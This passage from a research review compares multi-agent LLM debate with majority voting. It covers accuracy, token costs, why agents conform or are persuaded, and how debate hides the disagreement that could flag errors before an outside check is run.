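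Weaker members can also lower a mixed team's accuracy. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested all ten possible teams of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. They compared the vote on the models' initial independent answers with the vote after two rounds of debate, which used Du and colleagues' "additional advice" prompt. Every team got worse on CommonsenseQA. Averaged over the ten teams, accuracy fell by 3.4 percentage points on both CommonsenseQA and MMLU and rose by 0.3 points on GSM8K.

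The largest fall in accuracy, from 40% to 28% on MMLU, was in a team of one Llama agent and two Mistral agents. The team with one agent of each kind had the largest rise, from 57.8% to 63.4% on the same questions. But GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%, so a user who knew which model was strongest would have done better to ask only that one.

In many teams, accuracy kept falling as the debate continued. Wynn and colleagues found that more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and that agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Promising the agents a payoff for each right answer did not reduce these changes. Ferreira and colleagues found that corrections outnumbered harmful changes in a sample of ten mixed teams. The effect of an exchange on individual answers therefore seems to depend on the models and questions.

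### A large gain on logic puzzles

*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) reports much larger gains than the other studies. In its puzzles, each character is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. The agents work out everyone's role from statements such as "Violet and I have the same role". Each agent first proposes a complete solution. The group then discusses one character at a time, and each agent can revise its answer for that character. At the end, the agents vote on each role, and a supervisor model such as GPT-5 breaks ties.

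After discussion, the group's accuracy rose from 17% to 69% on four-character puzzles and from 3% to 36% on eight-character puzzles. Individual agents' average accuracy on the four-character puzzles also rose, from 35% to 77%, so the supervisor's tie-breaking can't explain the whole gain.

However, the initial vote was an unusually weak baseline, because it solved half as many four-character puzzles as the average agent did alone. A puzzle counts as solved only if every role is right, and voting on each role separately lets two weak agents spoil a strong agent's solution. The discussion also made each agent go through the puzzle again, one character at a time, which might have helped even without the other agents.

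The strength of the models mattered more than the format of the discussion. Teams of strong models did best, and mixing different strong models gave a modest further gain. Neither letting agents see one another's confidence nor giving them a second pass through the puzzle made a significant difference. Adding a fourth agent helped, but Wu and colleagues added the strongest one available, so the effect of team size is hard to separate from the effect of the added model's ability.

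The majority had a strong influence, especially on weaker models. Agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right role more than 97% of the time. Among agents that began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself 34% of the time and GPT-5-mini 30%, whereas the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 4% of the time in one of its teams. Of all changes of position, these rare corrections had the strongest positive association with final accuracy. Groups that began with no clear majority also tended to end with higher accuracy and less agreement.

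### What the exchange costs

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and providers usually charge by the token. A voting agent reads only the question, while a debating agent also reads the other agents' answers in every round, so reading costs rise quickly as the group grows.

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared groups of ten agents that exchanged answers over three rounds with a no-peer control, whose agents also wrote three answers each. Both groups ended with a vote. Unlike a blind-round vote, the control gave agents two chances to correct themselves. The questions came from difficult MMLU subjects and from GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and stranger numbers.

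| Questions and model | Debate: accuracy | Debate: tokens per question | Solo revision: accuracy | Solo revision: tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 18,240 | 61.0% | 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 23,816 | 48.3% | 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 17,809 | 41.0% | 5,335 |
| Hard MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 17,401 | 66.7% | 6,170 |
| Hard MMLU, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 28,631 | 65.3% | 12,831 |
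| Hard MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 18,723 | 47.7% | 7,009 |

Debate scored lower than simple voting in all six comparisons, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Most of the extra tokens were text the agents read. With Qwen and Llama, the agents wrote about as much in a debate as they did alone, or less.

The agents had little opportunity to examine one another's reasoning because their instructions limited each explanation to four lines, and the program cut the explanations they read to about 140 tokens. Letting one agent write a longer answer was sometimes a better use of tokens than adding agents. On the MMLU questions, a single Qwen agent allowed to do this scored 66.7% with only 619 tokens. But the same change lowered Ministral's accuracy on GSM-Hard from 24.7% to 18.7%, so longer answers are not a reliable substitute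 for more agents.

Ferreira and colleagues made the closest comparison at an equal number of answers. For each of 23 open-weight models, they compared a three-round debate between three copies with a vote among nine answers. Over four tasks in arithmetic, school mathematics, exam questions and everyday knowledge, single agents averaged 80.4%, debate 84.4% and voting 84.8%. Voting was clearly ahead only on everyday knowledge, by 2.3 points. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long.

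Whether exchanging answers beats voting can depend on the baseline. In Ferreira and colleagues' sample of ten mixed teams, the vote averaged 84.6% in the blind round and 87.2% after one exchange. Further rounds added nothing. The exchange therefore improved on a vote by the same agents, but Ferreira and colleagues conclude that using the same budget for extra independent answers works at least as well.

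Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical problem that can make debate look worse than it is. With models that write long answers, the debate transcript could exceed the amount of text the model could read, and the software gave no warning. Debate appeared to trail voting by 1.8 points before they corrected this, and the two were about level afterwards.

A stricter way to equalise costs is to make reading and reasoning share one allowance. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, write the number of tokens an agent has left for reasoning as

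g = W − q − (n − 1)m − c,

where W is the total allowance, q the length of the question, n the number of agents, m the average length of a peer's message and c a small fixed overhead. Suppose W is 2,000, the question takes 200 tokens, each message takes 300, and the overhead is negligible. An agent in a group of three has 1,200 tokens left for its own reasoning. In a group of six it has only 300, which may be too few to finish a solution. Adding agents can then lower the group's accuracy even though it adds votes.

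Nguyen and colleagues tested five open models on four reasoning tasks. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 combinations of token allowance and group size, and debate was significantly ahead in only 0.5%. The gap was largest when the allowance was small and nearly disappeared when it was large, so the result is most relevant to applications that limit tokens tightly. They also note that Wunderlich and colleagues (2026) found the opposite ranking when each agent had a separate context, so the ranking can depend on how experimenters count the budget.

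### Designs that beat voting

The best evidence for debate comes from versions that change the basic procedure. Zhu and colleagues tested a method in which agents start from deliberately varied answers and learn to state and use confidence more accurately. Across six benchmarks, the full method averaged 76.0% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 74.3% for a vote of five, and 70.8% with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 68.5%. The largest gain was for Llama on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that the training did not include, where the score rose from 29.0% to 35.2%.

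The varied starting answers contributed less on their own, raising average accuracy by about 0.7 points for Qwen and 1 point for Llama while lowering both models' accuracy on MMLU. Training seems to matter more. When Zhu and colleagues kept the varied answers but rewarded the agents only for being right, average accuracy was 74.0% for Qwen and 70.0% for Llama. Also rewarding accurate confidence raised it to 76.0% and 70.8%.

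Untrained agents give little useful information about their confidence. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, between 79% and 96% of the confidence scores in the blind round were the maximum of 100, whether or not the answers were right. This may help explain why displaying confidence had little effect in the logic puzzles.

The comparison with voting still gives debate an advantage. The full method draws ten first answers and then revises five of them over several rounds, whereas the vote uses only five answers. The full method also requires a model trained on questions with known answers, though users don't need to know the answers to new questions. A vote among copies of the trained model, with as many answers as the debate uses, would show more clearly how much the exchange adds.

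Other recent papers report smaller gains. *HCP-MAD* (2026) combines different models and ends some debates with a weighted vote that takes the earlier discussion into account. It scored 54.0% on GPQA, compared with 52.5% when a simple vote of independent agents replaced the weighted one. These percentages match 107 and 104 right answers on the 198-question version of the test, a difference of three. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also reports a slight average advantage for debate with open-weight models, but many wins and losses on individual questions cancel out. If a program could predict which questions would benefit, it could use debate only for those and a vote for the rest.

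### How far the results extend

Most of this evidence comes from small or older models. Choi and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Bertalanič and Fortuna mainly used models with seven or eight billion parameters. The commercial models in the other studies, such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, were smaller, cheaper versions of their developers' leading models, and newer ones have since replaced them.

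A larger model doesn't necessarily benefit more from exchanging answers. In a preliminary test on GSM-Hard, Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debate between copies of Qwen2.5-32B scored 58.6%, compared with 63.0% for solo revision. On average, 96.5% of the debating agents ended up giving the group's most common answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna leave open whether frontier models, or models trained to reason at length before answering, would behave the same way.

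Ferreira and colleagues chose small models partly because frontier models get nearly everything right on the usual benchmarks, which leaves little for debate to improve. Harder questions would avoid this problem and might also make debate more useful. Zhu and colleagues compared 62 sets of questions and found that on the sets where the model was less accurate, the blind-round answers were more varied and the gains from debate tended to be larger.

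## Controlled experiments on why agents change their answers

Comparisons with voting show whether a group's answer improves, but not why its members change theirs. An agent may change its answer because it reconsidered on its own, conformed to its peers, or found an argument persuasive. Only persuasion would suggest that the exchange had exposed a weak assumption, and even then the argument might be a bad one. To separate these causes, experimenters control what each agent sees.

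### Answers with and without reasons

Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o agents that had disagreed about exam questions changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone. Of the 3,277 answers they kept, the agents switched 960 (29.3%) to a peer's answer when they saw only what the others had answered, which the paper calls "strict conformity". They switched another 487 to a peer's answer only when they could also read the reasoning, which is the closest this design comes to isolating persuasion.

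| Agent adopted a peer's answer after seeing | Total | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Reasoning as well, but not answers only | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Bare answers corrected slightly more errors than they caused. The changes that needed reasoning caused slightly more errors than they corrected, although a difference of 20 could be due to chance. Persuasion was therefore no more reliable than conformity in this experiment.

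The categories are approximate. An agent that sees only a peer's answer may work out a good reason for it rather than merely conform. The design also counts an agent as conforming if seeing the answer alone was enough to change its response, even if the argument would have persuaded it too. Each agent also reconsidered alone only once. When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o the same science questions three times under identical conditions, pairs of its answers differed 22% of the time. Some of the "stable" answers would probably have changed on a second attempt, so the 29.3% probably includes some reconsideration.

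Seeing peers' answers can also make an agent less likely to change its own. Qwen3-Plus changed 74% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, but only 48% when it could see its peers' answers.

### How many peers are right

To test how the number of correct peers affects an agent's answer, Hao and colleagues took 250 agents that had kept a wrong answer when they reconsidered alone. They used the known solutions to construct four peer answers for each agent. When none of the four was right, the agent ended with the right answer 5.6% of the time. This rose to 14.0% with one right peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. The peers gave no reasons, so the rise cannot be due to argument.

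This doesn't show that agents recognise right answers, because a wrong answer might have gained as much from the same support. In a separate test, GPT-4o abandoned a right answer only 5% of the time when three peers gave the same wrong answer and one gave the right one. But most of those cases came from questions on which all five agents had agreed at first. A majority seems to have much more influence when the model is uncertain.

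Comparing agents that had right and wrong answers but equal support is a better test of recognition. The table covers agents that kept their first answer when they reconsidered alone. Every agent with a wrong answer had at least one peer with the right one.

| Peers with the same first answer | Right agents that adopted a wrong answer: answers only | With reasoning | Wrong agents that adopted the right answer: answers only | With reasoning |
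|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 95.9% | 60.1% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 61.3% | 47.9% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 24.9% | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 6.5% | 18.9% | 14.8% |

After adjusting for support, Hao and colleagues found that wrong agents moved to a right answer eight or nine percentage points more often than right agents moved to a wrong one, which suggests that the agents had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But an agent that was alone in being right almost always gave up its answer after reading the others' reasoning, and 49% of the wrong agents had no right peer to learn from.

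These individual changes did not improve the group's decisions. On the disputed questions, the average agent was right 42.2% of the time after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after the full exchange. But the majority vote over all 4,900 questions was right 77.35% of the time in both cases. Compared with solo revision, the exchange corrected 107 group answers but made another 107 wrong, and it used 57% more tokens.

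### Good and bad reasons

Hao and colleagues also tested which kinds of reasoning lead an agent to change its answer. They chose 100 questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, told the agent that its earlier answer had been the right one, and showed it a wrong answer from a single peer. The table gives the share of 500 cases in which each model adopted the wrong answer.

| What accompanied the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
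|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text that did not address the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but false argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The false argument was the most effective with all three models, which suggests that the content of an argument matters. Generic text that only looked like reasoning, such as phrases about how well the answer fitted "the overall context", also swayed GPT-4o, but it made DeepSeek less likely to adopt the answer than a bare claim did. The false arguments were longer than the generic text, so length may explain part of their effect. The percentages would be lower in an ordinary exchange, because the experimenters chose questions on which the model was vulnerable. In about half of the cases, the prompt attributed a right answer to GPT-4o that it had not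 given.

Hao and colleagues told the fifth of agents most likely to adopt a peer's answer to change their own only for a concrete reason. Harmful changes fell by 1.4 percentage points, but helpful ones fell by 2.1, and accuracy did not measurably improve. When they gave the instruction only to agents that they knew were right and judged most at risk of changing, accuracy rose from 43% to 57%, but a user who already knew which agents were right would not need the exchange.

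### Answers that come before the reasoning

Agents usually write their reasoning before their revised answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested whether that reasoning led to the answer, using groups of three identical agents and 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety. In their no-peer control, the agents revised their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing one another's answers.

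For each response in which an agent changed its answer, the researchers cut off the written reasoning at some point. To force an immediate answer, they added the words that introduce a final answer and checked which option the model then gave the highest probability. At the earliest cut-off point, the agent had read its peers' messages but had not written any reasoning of its own.

| Model | Forced answer already matched the later answer: debate | Without peers |
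|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In about half to two-thirds of the changes made in debate, the new answer was already the agent's most likely answer before it began to explain it. An explanation written afterwards is therefore poor evidence of what changed the answer.

On Qwen, Batra and colleagues also replaced the agent's reasoning with other text. Neutral filler left a gap of 47 percentage points between the two conditions. Reasoning about an unrelated question reduced the gap to less than five points, mostly because the match without peers rose to 48.0%. This may be because an agent working alone tends to repeat its old answer at first, and unrelated text weakens that tendency. If so, part of the original gap arises because a debating agent can read the new answer in a peer's message, while an agent working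 alone has to find it.

An early change doesn't prove conformity either, because the agent had already read its peers' arguments, and a good one could have persuaded it before it wrote anything. The forced answer shows when an agent changed its answer, but not whether it had a good reason.

### The message and its source

To find out which part of a peer's message had the most influence, Batra and colleagues showed agents the answer alone, the reasoning without its final line, or both. They measured the odds of an agent giving the peer's answer rather than its own previous one. For Qwen, the answer alone multiplied these odds by about 1.8, the reasoning alone by 3.7, and the full message by 7. On a logarithmic scale, where the two separate effects can be added, the reasoning contributed 69% of the sum for Qwen and 60% for Gemma.

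This seems to conflict with the results for GPT-4o, where bare answers raised the rate of change by 9.9 percentage points and reasoning added only 3.7. But Hao and colleagues showed reasoning only together with answers, so they attributed to the answers any change that either could have caused. Removing the final line also doesn't fully separate the answer from the reasoning, because the remaining reasoning often makes the answer clear. Neither design tests whether the reasoning that led an agent to change its answer was sound.

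Batra and colleagues found that agents judge a response partly by whether it is labelled as their own, not only by its content. The researchers swapped the labels on an agent's own previous response and a peer's, leaving the text unchanged. Labelling a response as the agent's own multiplied the odds that the agent would give that response's answer by 2.1 on Qwen, 3.0 on Llama and 3.7 on Gemma. Moving the response to a different position in the prompt had almost no effect.

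The description of the peer also affected whether agents adopted its answer. The researchers described the peer as either a professor or a member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. Changing a poor record to a strong one multiplied the odds that the agent chose the peer's answer by 1.8 on Qwen, 2.4 on Llama and 6.7 on Gemma. Changing the member of the public to a professor had almost no effect on Qwen and Llama and roughly doubled the odds on Gemma. On all three models, a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. Giving more weight to a source that is usually right is reasonable, but the researchers had invented these records, and the agents could not check them.

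### Agreement without a change of premise

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for signs of conformity inside the models. They asked two-step questions, such as what the capital is of the country where the Sagrada Família is located. After an agent had answered correctly, three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, without anyone naming the country. If the agent then switched to Rome, it might now place the church in Italy, or it might still place it in Spain and only be repeating the peers' answer.

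The proportion of agents that gave in ranged from 8% for Qwen3.5-4B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. Ni and Zou examined these agents with a method that translates a model's internal activity into words it is close to producing. The original intermediate step, such as Spain, was among the top 100 words more often than an unrelated alternative, by 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 24 in Gemma-4-E4B, 22 in Qwen3.6-27B and only 3 in Llama.

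In three of the four models, some agents adopted the majority's answer while still representing a premise that contradicted it. This is evidence against persuasion in those cases, because an agent persuaded by consistent reasoning should also have changed the premise. But a model may represent Spain internally only because the question mentions the church, without believing that the answer is Madrid.

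When Ni and Zou hid the agent's own earlier answer, the original premise became detectable in Llama as well, so an agent doesn't need to reread its answer to represent the premise. With the answer hidden, 89% of Qwen3.5-4B agents gave in, up from 8%. This fits the effect of the authorship labels, since in both experiments an agent's visible earlier answer helped keep it from changing its position. An experimenter can therefore make the same model look stubborn or compliant by changing what it sees of its own work.

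### What happens to the group

In Batra and colleagues' experiments, three rounds of debate raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points over the initial vote with Qwen and Gemma. The gain of 0.5 points with Llama could be due to chance. These figures exclude questions on which the program could not read an agent's answer. Including them would raise the gain to about three points, but only because unreadable answers counted as wrong and were most common in the blind round. Debate was clearly more accurate than the same number of rounds of solo revision only with Llama, whose accuracy fell when its agents revised alone.

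Compared with solo revision, debate raised the share of questions on which all three agents gave the same wrong answer by 3.1 percentage points on Qwen, 3.6 on Gemma and 7.4 on Llama. When the initial majority was wrong, debating agents on Qwen and Llama all ended up with its answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% on Qwen and 43% on Llama without an exchange.

When groups that started with a two-to-one split became unanimous, they usually adopted the original majority's answer (73% to 83% of the time, depending on the model). On Qwen, the proportion was 76% both for groups that ended right and for groups that ended wrong, so the successful groups were no more likely to have overturned the majority.

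Batra and colleagues continued some debates for twelve rounds. By the end, 94% to 99% of the groups that had initially disagreed were unanimous, compared with about 36% when the agents revised their answers alone. They also calculated the effective number of independent votes among the three agents. On initially disputed questions with known answers, this number fell to 1.02–1.07 with debate and stayed between 1.70 and 2.10 without it.

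This loss of independence follows almost automatically from unanimity, because agents with the same answer are right or wrong together. The number would be just as low if a sound argument had persuaded everyone, so it shows that the final agreement is worth about one vote, but not why the agents agree. The rise in unanimous errors is clearer evidence that the exchange did harm.

In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tried to identify good discussions from the way agents interact. Their scores rise with well-argued changes of position, responses to other agents, evenly shared influence and gradual agreement. On 100 exam questions, the average score correlated with a correct final answer at 0.52 to 0.57, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 for consensus. When the initial majority was wrong, groups recovered in 74% of high-scoring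 debates and 40% of low-scoring ones. However, a group can hardly recover unless some agents change their answers, and such changes raise the score, so the correlation doesn't establish that better discussion caused the recoveries.

### Debates about opinions

Opinion questions have no agreed right answer, so an experimenter can measure whether agents change their positions but not whether they improve them. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three agents discuss 50 questions from international surveys, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Some groups used copies of one model and others used different models. After answering alone, the agents took turns replying to one another. They received a friendly instruction to look for common ground, a hostile instruction to test every position for weaknesses,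 or a neutral prompt with no instruction about tone.

The tone strongly affected how much agreement the agents reported. In friendly turns, agents reported strong agreement with the previous message in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with 10% to 19% in hostile turns. A separate model that read the replies without seeing these reports or the instructions gave the same rating in 82% to 92% of cases. But the agents' answers to the survey questions hardly changed. Their last answer matched their first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, depending on the group.

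Qian also secretly told some agents to oppose the message they were answering. Their partners reported mild disagreement in 76% of replies, up from 26% in the original debates, but changed their answers in only 7.7% of cases, up from 6.4%. This shows that an agent told to disagree rarely changes its partner's position, but a good argument might still do so, since the opponent might have been defending a view that neither agent held.

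Some agents appeared to change their minds. Agents that strongly agreed with a peer that had just opposed them switched their answers in 55% to 100% of cases, depending on the group, although each group had no more than 20 such cases. In one example, GPT-5.6 Terra first answered that homosexuality was "not a moral issue", then changed to "morally acceptable" after another model argued that the first answer could seem to avoid the survey's question. The agent reported its agreement and its new answer in the same response, so the pattern can't establish that the argument caused the switch.

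Qian's most direct test of an argument's effect compared a peer's real message with filler, a neutral sentence repeated to about the same length. The agent then rated its agreement with its own earlier statement from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). When the two agents continued to disagree, Qwen3.8-27B's average rating was 6.7 after the filler and 5.8 after the real message. The other model tested, Inkling, barely changed its rating. An argument can therefore weaken an agent's support for its stated reasons without changing its answer. The test doesn't show whether a poor argument would have had the same effect.

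### Do agents treat facts and opinions differently?

Differences in design could explain much of why agents in these experiments appeared to converge on questions with right answers but not on opinions. Hao and colleagues kept only questions on which the agents had disagreed, whereas Qian did not select for disagreement. In Qian's example about university education, both agents began by completely disagreeing with the statement, so neither had a different answer to adopt. Hao and colleagues also told agents to reconsider, whereas Qian told them not to change position merely because the prompt asked them to report it.

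Batra and colleagues used the same procedure for both kinds of question, and their results do not support the contrast. With Qwen, unanimity was higher after debate than after solo revision by 37 percentage points on moral trade-offs, 34 on public policy, and 20 on academic problems.

Agents that start with opposing opinions can also converge. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model opposing personas and had them discuss subjective choices, including survey questions, for ten rounds. Every conversation they analysed began in disagreement, and agreement became more common over the rounds. In *DEBATE* (2025), a benchmark that compares role-playing agents with people, the agents also converged much more than human groups did.

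One possible explanation for these results is that a model has a default opinion and exchanges draw its copies back towards it. Agents that start with the default would then keep their opinion, while agents assigned a persona would gradually abandon it. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) gives this some support. Across models and discussion formats, the group's majority opinion matched the model's own direct answer in 65% to 76% of cases. The explanation is still conjecture, because none of these experiments changed a model's default opinion to see where the group would end up.

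Qian suggests instead that the agents rarely changed position because they had the same information, and proposes giving them different documents, tools or environments. This is also untested, and it can't be the whole explanation, since copies of GPT-4o with identical information often changed their answers to exam questions. Agents may also treat disagreement about a fact as a sign that someone is mistaken, but accept disagreement about an opinion. Testing this would require questions of both kinds with the same initial split, the same instructions and a no-peer control.

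Even when agents with opposing personas converge, it is unclear whether they have persuaded each other. Simhi and colleagues trained a classifier to detect agreement in the models' internal activity. Its readings fluctuated too much to track agreement within a single conversation, but on average they shifted only after the agents had said they agreed.

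## What an exchange does to disagreement as a warning sign

Testing an answer usually takes more effort or causes more disruption than asking another agent for its opinion. Stopping writes to a shop's database disrupts the shop, so the owner wouldn't want to do it for every slow query. Disagreement in the blind round can help the owner decide when to run the test. If agents that worked separately name different causes, at least one of them is wrong or has only part of the answer, and the test is probably worth running. If they all name the same cause, the owner may skip the test. Disagreement is useful for this decision only if groups disagree more often when their majority is wrong than when it is right, and if someone records the disagreement before an exchange removes it.

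### How well disagreement predicts errors

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had several models write programs separately and counted two programs as agreeing if their outputs matched on a shared set of inputs. Programs passed further tests 95.2% of the time when all the models agreed and 52.9% of the time when they were split. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority answer was right on 90.9% of the 319 unanimous items and 63.1% of the other 681.

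A program can use this difference to save money. Liu asked two models first and consulted two more only if the first two disagreed. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, this matched the full panel's 95.6% accuracy with an average of 2.2 answers per problem instead of four.

Skipping the check on unanimous answers would be much riskier in science than in mathematics. When Liu's four models all agreed on an answer, it was right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 76.9% of the time on the science benchmark GPQA.

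A second model can give a warning without producing its own answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how low a probability a second model assigns to the first model's answer. This measure predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did on exam questions, trivia and school mathematics.

Disagreement can also reflect a conflict of values. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) had five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano decide whether to remove social media comments. Each copy had a different priority, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Disagreement among human raters correlated at 0.41 with a score that combined the agents' decisions with the similarity of their reasoning, and at 0.34 with the split in votes alone. Wawer and Chudziak single out cases in which agents gave similar reasons but reached different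 decisions. No test can settle such a case, so a person has to decide which value matters more.

### When one vote can change the result

Suppose seven agents vote on whether a program is correct, and someone replaces one agent's vote with the result of a test. The vote margin, the difference between the two sides, is 7 for a unanimous vote, 5 for 6–1, 3 for 5–2 and 1 for 4–3. Replacing one vote can turn 5–2 into 4–3, but the same side still wins. The winning side can change only if the original split is 4–3, the test contradicts the majority, and the replaced vote came from the majority.

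In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), Shu writes the expected change in accuracy as

P(4–3 split) × [P(correction given a 4–3 split) − P(new error given a 4–3 split)].

The share of 4–3 splits therefore limits how much even a perfect test can add as a single vote. Shu's seven judges split 4–3 on 98 of 600 programs. On those 98, replacing one vote with a test result raised accuracy by an average of 5.8 percentage points, though this gain could be due to chance. Over all 600 programs, the gain is about 1 point (98/600 × 5.8). If an exchange turns every 4–3 split into a larger majority, the gain is zero.

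This limit applies only if the test counts as one vote among seven. A user who trusts the test more than the agents can accept its result, but still has to choose which programs to test.

### Seven judges before and after debate

Shu's experiment measured what debate does to these splits. Seven judges, each from a different provider, assessed solutions that seven other models had written for short programming problems. The judges first decided separately whether each solution was correct. In each of three debate rounds, they then read the other six verdicts, with up to 400 characters of reasoning for each, and decided again. A full set of tests determined whether each solution was actually correct. The outside check ran only a fixed fifth of those tests, so it could miss bugs.

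The experiment dropped a solution from later rounds if any judge's verdict on it was unreadable, so the table covers the 291 solutions that stayed in for every round. For the last row, Shu replaced each of the seven votes, one at a time, with the result of the check, which gives 291 × 7 = 2,037 replacements per round.

| | Blind round | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous decisions | 39.5% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
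| 4–3 splits | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Individual verdicts changed since the previous round | – | 11.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy of the majority | 91.8% | 92.4% | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Replacements that changed the majority's decision | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One round produced almost all of the agreement but corrected only two decisions. On a slightly larger set of 323 solutions, 96.3% of the verdicts that changed in that round moved towards the majority the judge had just seen.

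In the blind round, the majority was wrong on 24 solutions, and the judges were unanimous on 8 of those. After the third round, the majority was wrong on 22, and the judges were unanimous on all of them. Shu concludes that debate removed the dissent that had accompanied two-thirds of the errors. But in the blind round the judges had also split on 160 (60%) of the 267 solutions that the majority got right. A split was therefore a weak warning on these 291 solutions even before the debate, since the majority was wrong on 9% of the split decisions and 7% of the unanimous ones. Narrow splits were a much clearer warning in the full set of 600, where the majority was right on 65.3% of the 4–3 splits and 85.5% of the rest.

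The evidence about the outside check is also thin. All eight changes in the blind round were corrections, but they came from only two solutions, each with four majority votes that the check could replace. The check could not have changed any result in rounds 2 and 3, because no 4–3 splits remained.

A smaller test on MATH-500 shows a clearer loss. One round of debate raised unanimity from 73.8% to 97.2% of 141 cases, and the number of unanimous decisions that were wrong rose from 1 to 7. The error rate among unanimous decisions therefore rose from about 1% to 5%.

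The main limitation of the programming experiment is that it lost most of the contested cases. Of the 98 solutions that originally split the judges 4–3, only 10 were among the 291 solutions. In the blind round, the majority was right on 70.8% of the solutions that were dropped in the first debate round and 92.0% of those that remained. One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, contributed to 256 of the 277 losses in that round. With this judge excluded, unanimity still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% on 298 solutions, so the convergence doesn't depend on one faulty model. But the experiment can't show whether the judges would have converged as strongly on the hardest cases, which most need a check.

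### How much of the agreement comes from peers

Shu repeated the first debate round under other conditions to find out why the judges converged. The table covers 280 solutions that had readable verdicts in every condition. The random verdicts were unrelated to the solution and came with stock justifications.

| What the judges saw before deciding again | Unanimous decisions | Share of the increase under full debate |
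|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 78.2% | 69% |
| Only a request to take a second look | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Peers' real verdicts | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Peers' real verdicts and reasoning | 93.9% | 100% |

Unanimity in the blind round was 43.2%, so most of the increase occurred without any exchange. Seeing the peers' verdicts raised unanimity by another 6 percentage points, and seeing their reasoning raised it by a further 4.3. The last increase may not be due to persuasion, because the reasoning also made the prompt longer.

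The random verdicts produced less agreement than a second look alone, but they affected how the judges changed their verdicts. On a similar set of solutions, 89.5% of changed verdicts moved towards the random majority.

A second look may remove less disagreement in other settings than it did in Shu's experiment. It removed a net 71% of the splits there, but most divided groups in Batra and colleagues' experiments stayed divided when their members revised alone. Agreement was easier for Shu's judges because they had only two verdicts to choose from and most of the contested solutions had already dropped out.

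Shu recommends running the outside check before any second look or exchange. A program can also save the blind-round votes and use them after the exchange to decide what to check, since the exchange changes only later votes. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) supports keeping the disagreements with a proof that a judge who sees only the points on which agents agree can do no better, on average, than one who sees everything they wrote. The judge does worse if the omitted disagreements contain information about the right answer that the agreed points lack.

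Contradictions between explanations could be another warning sign, but debate can hide them too. Wang and Yang compared the explanations of agents that had chosen the same answer to a medical question. After one round of debate, contradictions fell from 14.4% to 5.4% of the compared steps, yet the explanations became slightly less similar. The fall in contradictions is uncertain because the comparison leaves out the 14% of questions on which no two agents agreed after the debate. Those questions also show that an exchange doesn't always produce agreement.

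### When a minority should overrule the majority

A program could use any disagreement that survives the exchange to find cases where the majority should be overruled. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions for two rounds. They remained split 2–1 on 686 questions, far more disagreement than in Shu's experiment. The agents had different roles, including an auditor told to resist conformity, which may have helped preserve their disagreement.

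The lone agent was right on 175 of the split questions, or 25.5%. Siding with it in only those cases would have raised the group's accuracy from 74.3% to 84.3%. But a split did not help identify those cases, because the majority was right about as often on the split questions (74.5%) as on all questions.

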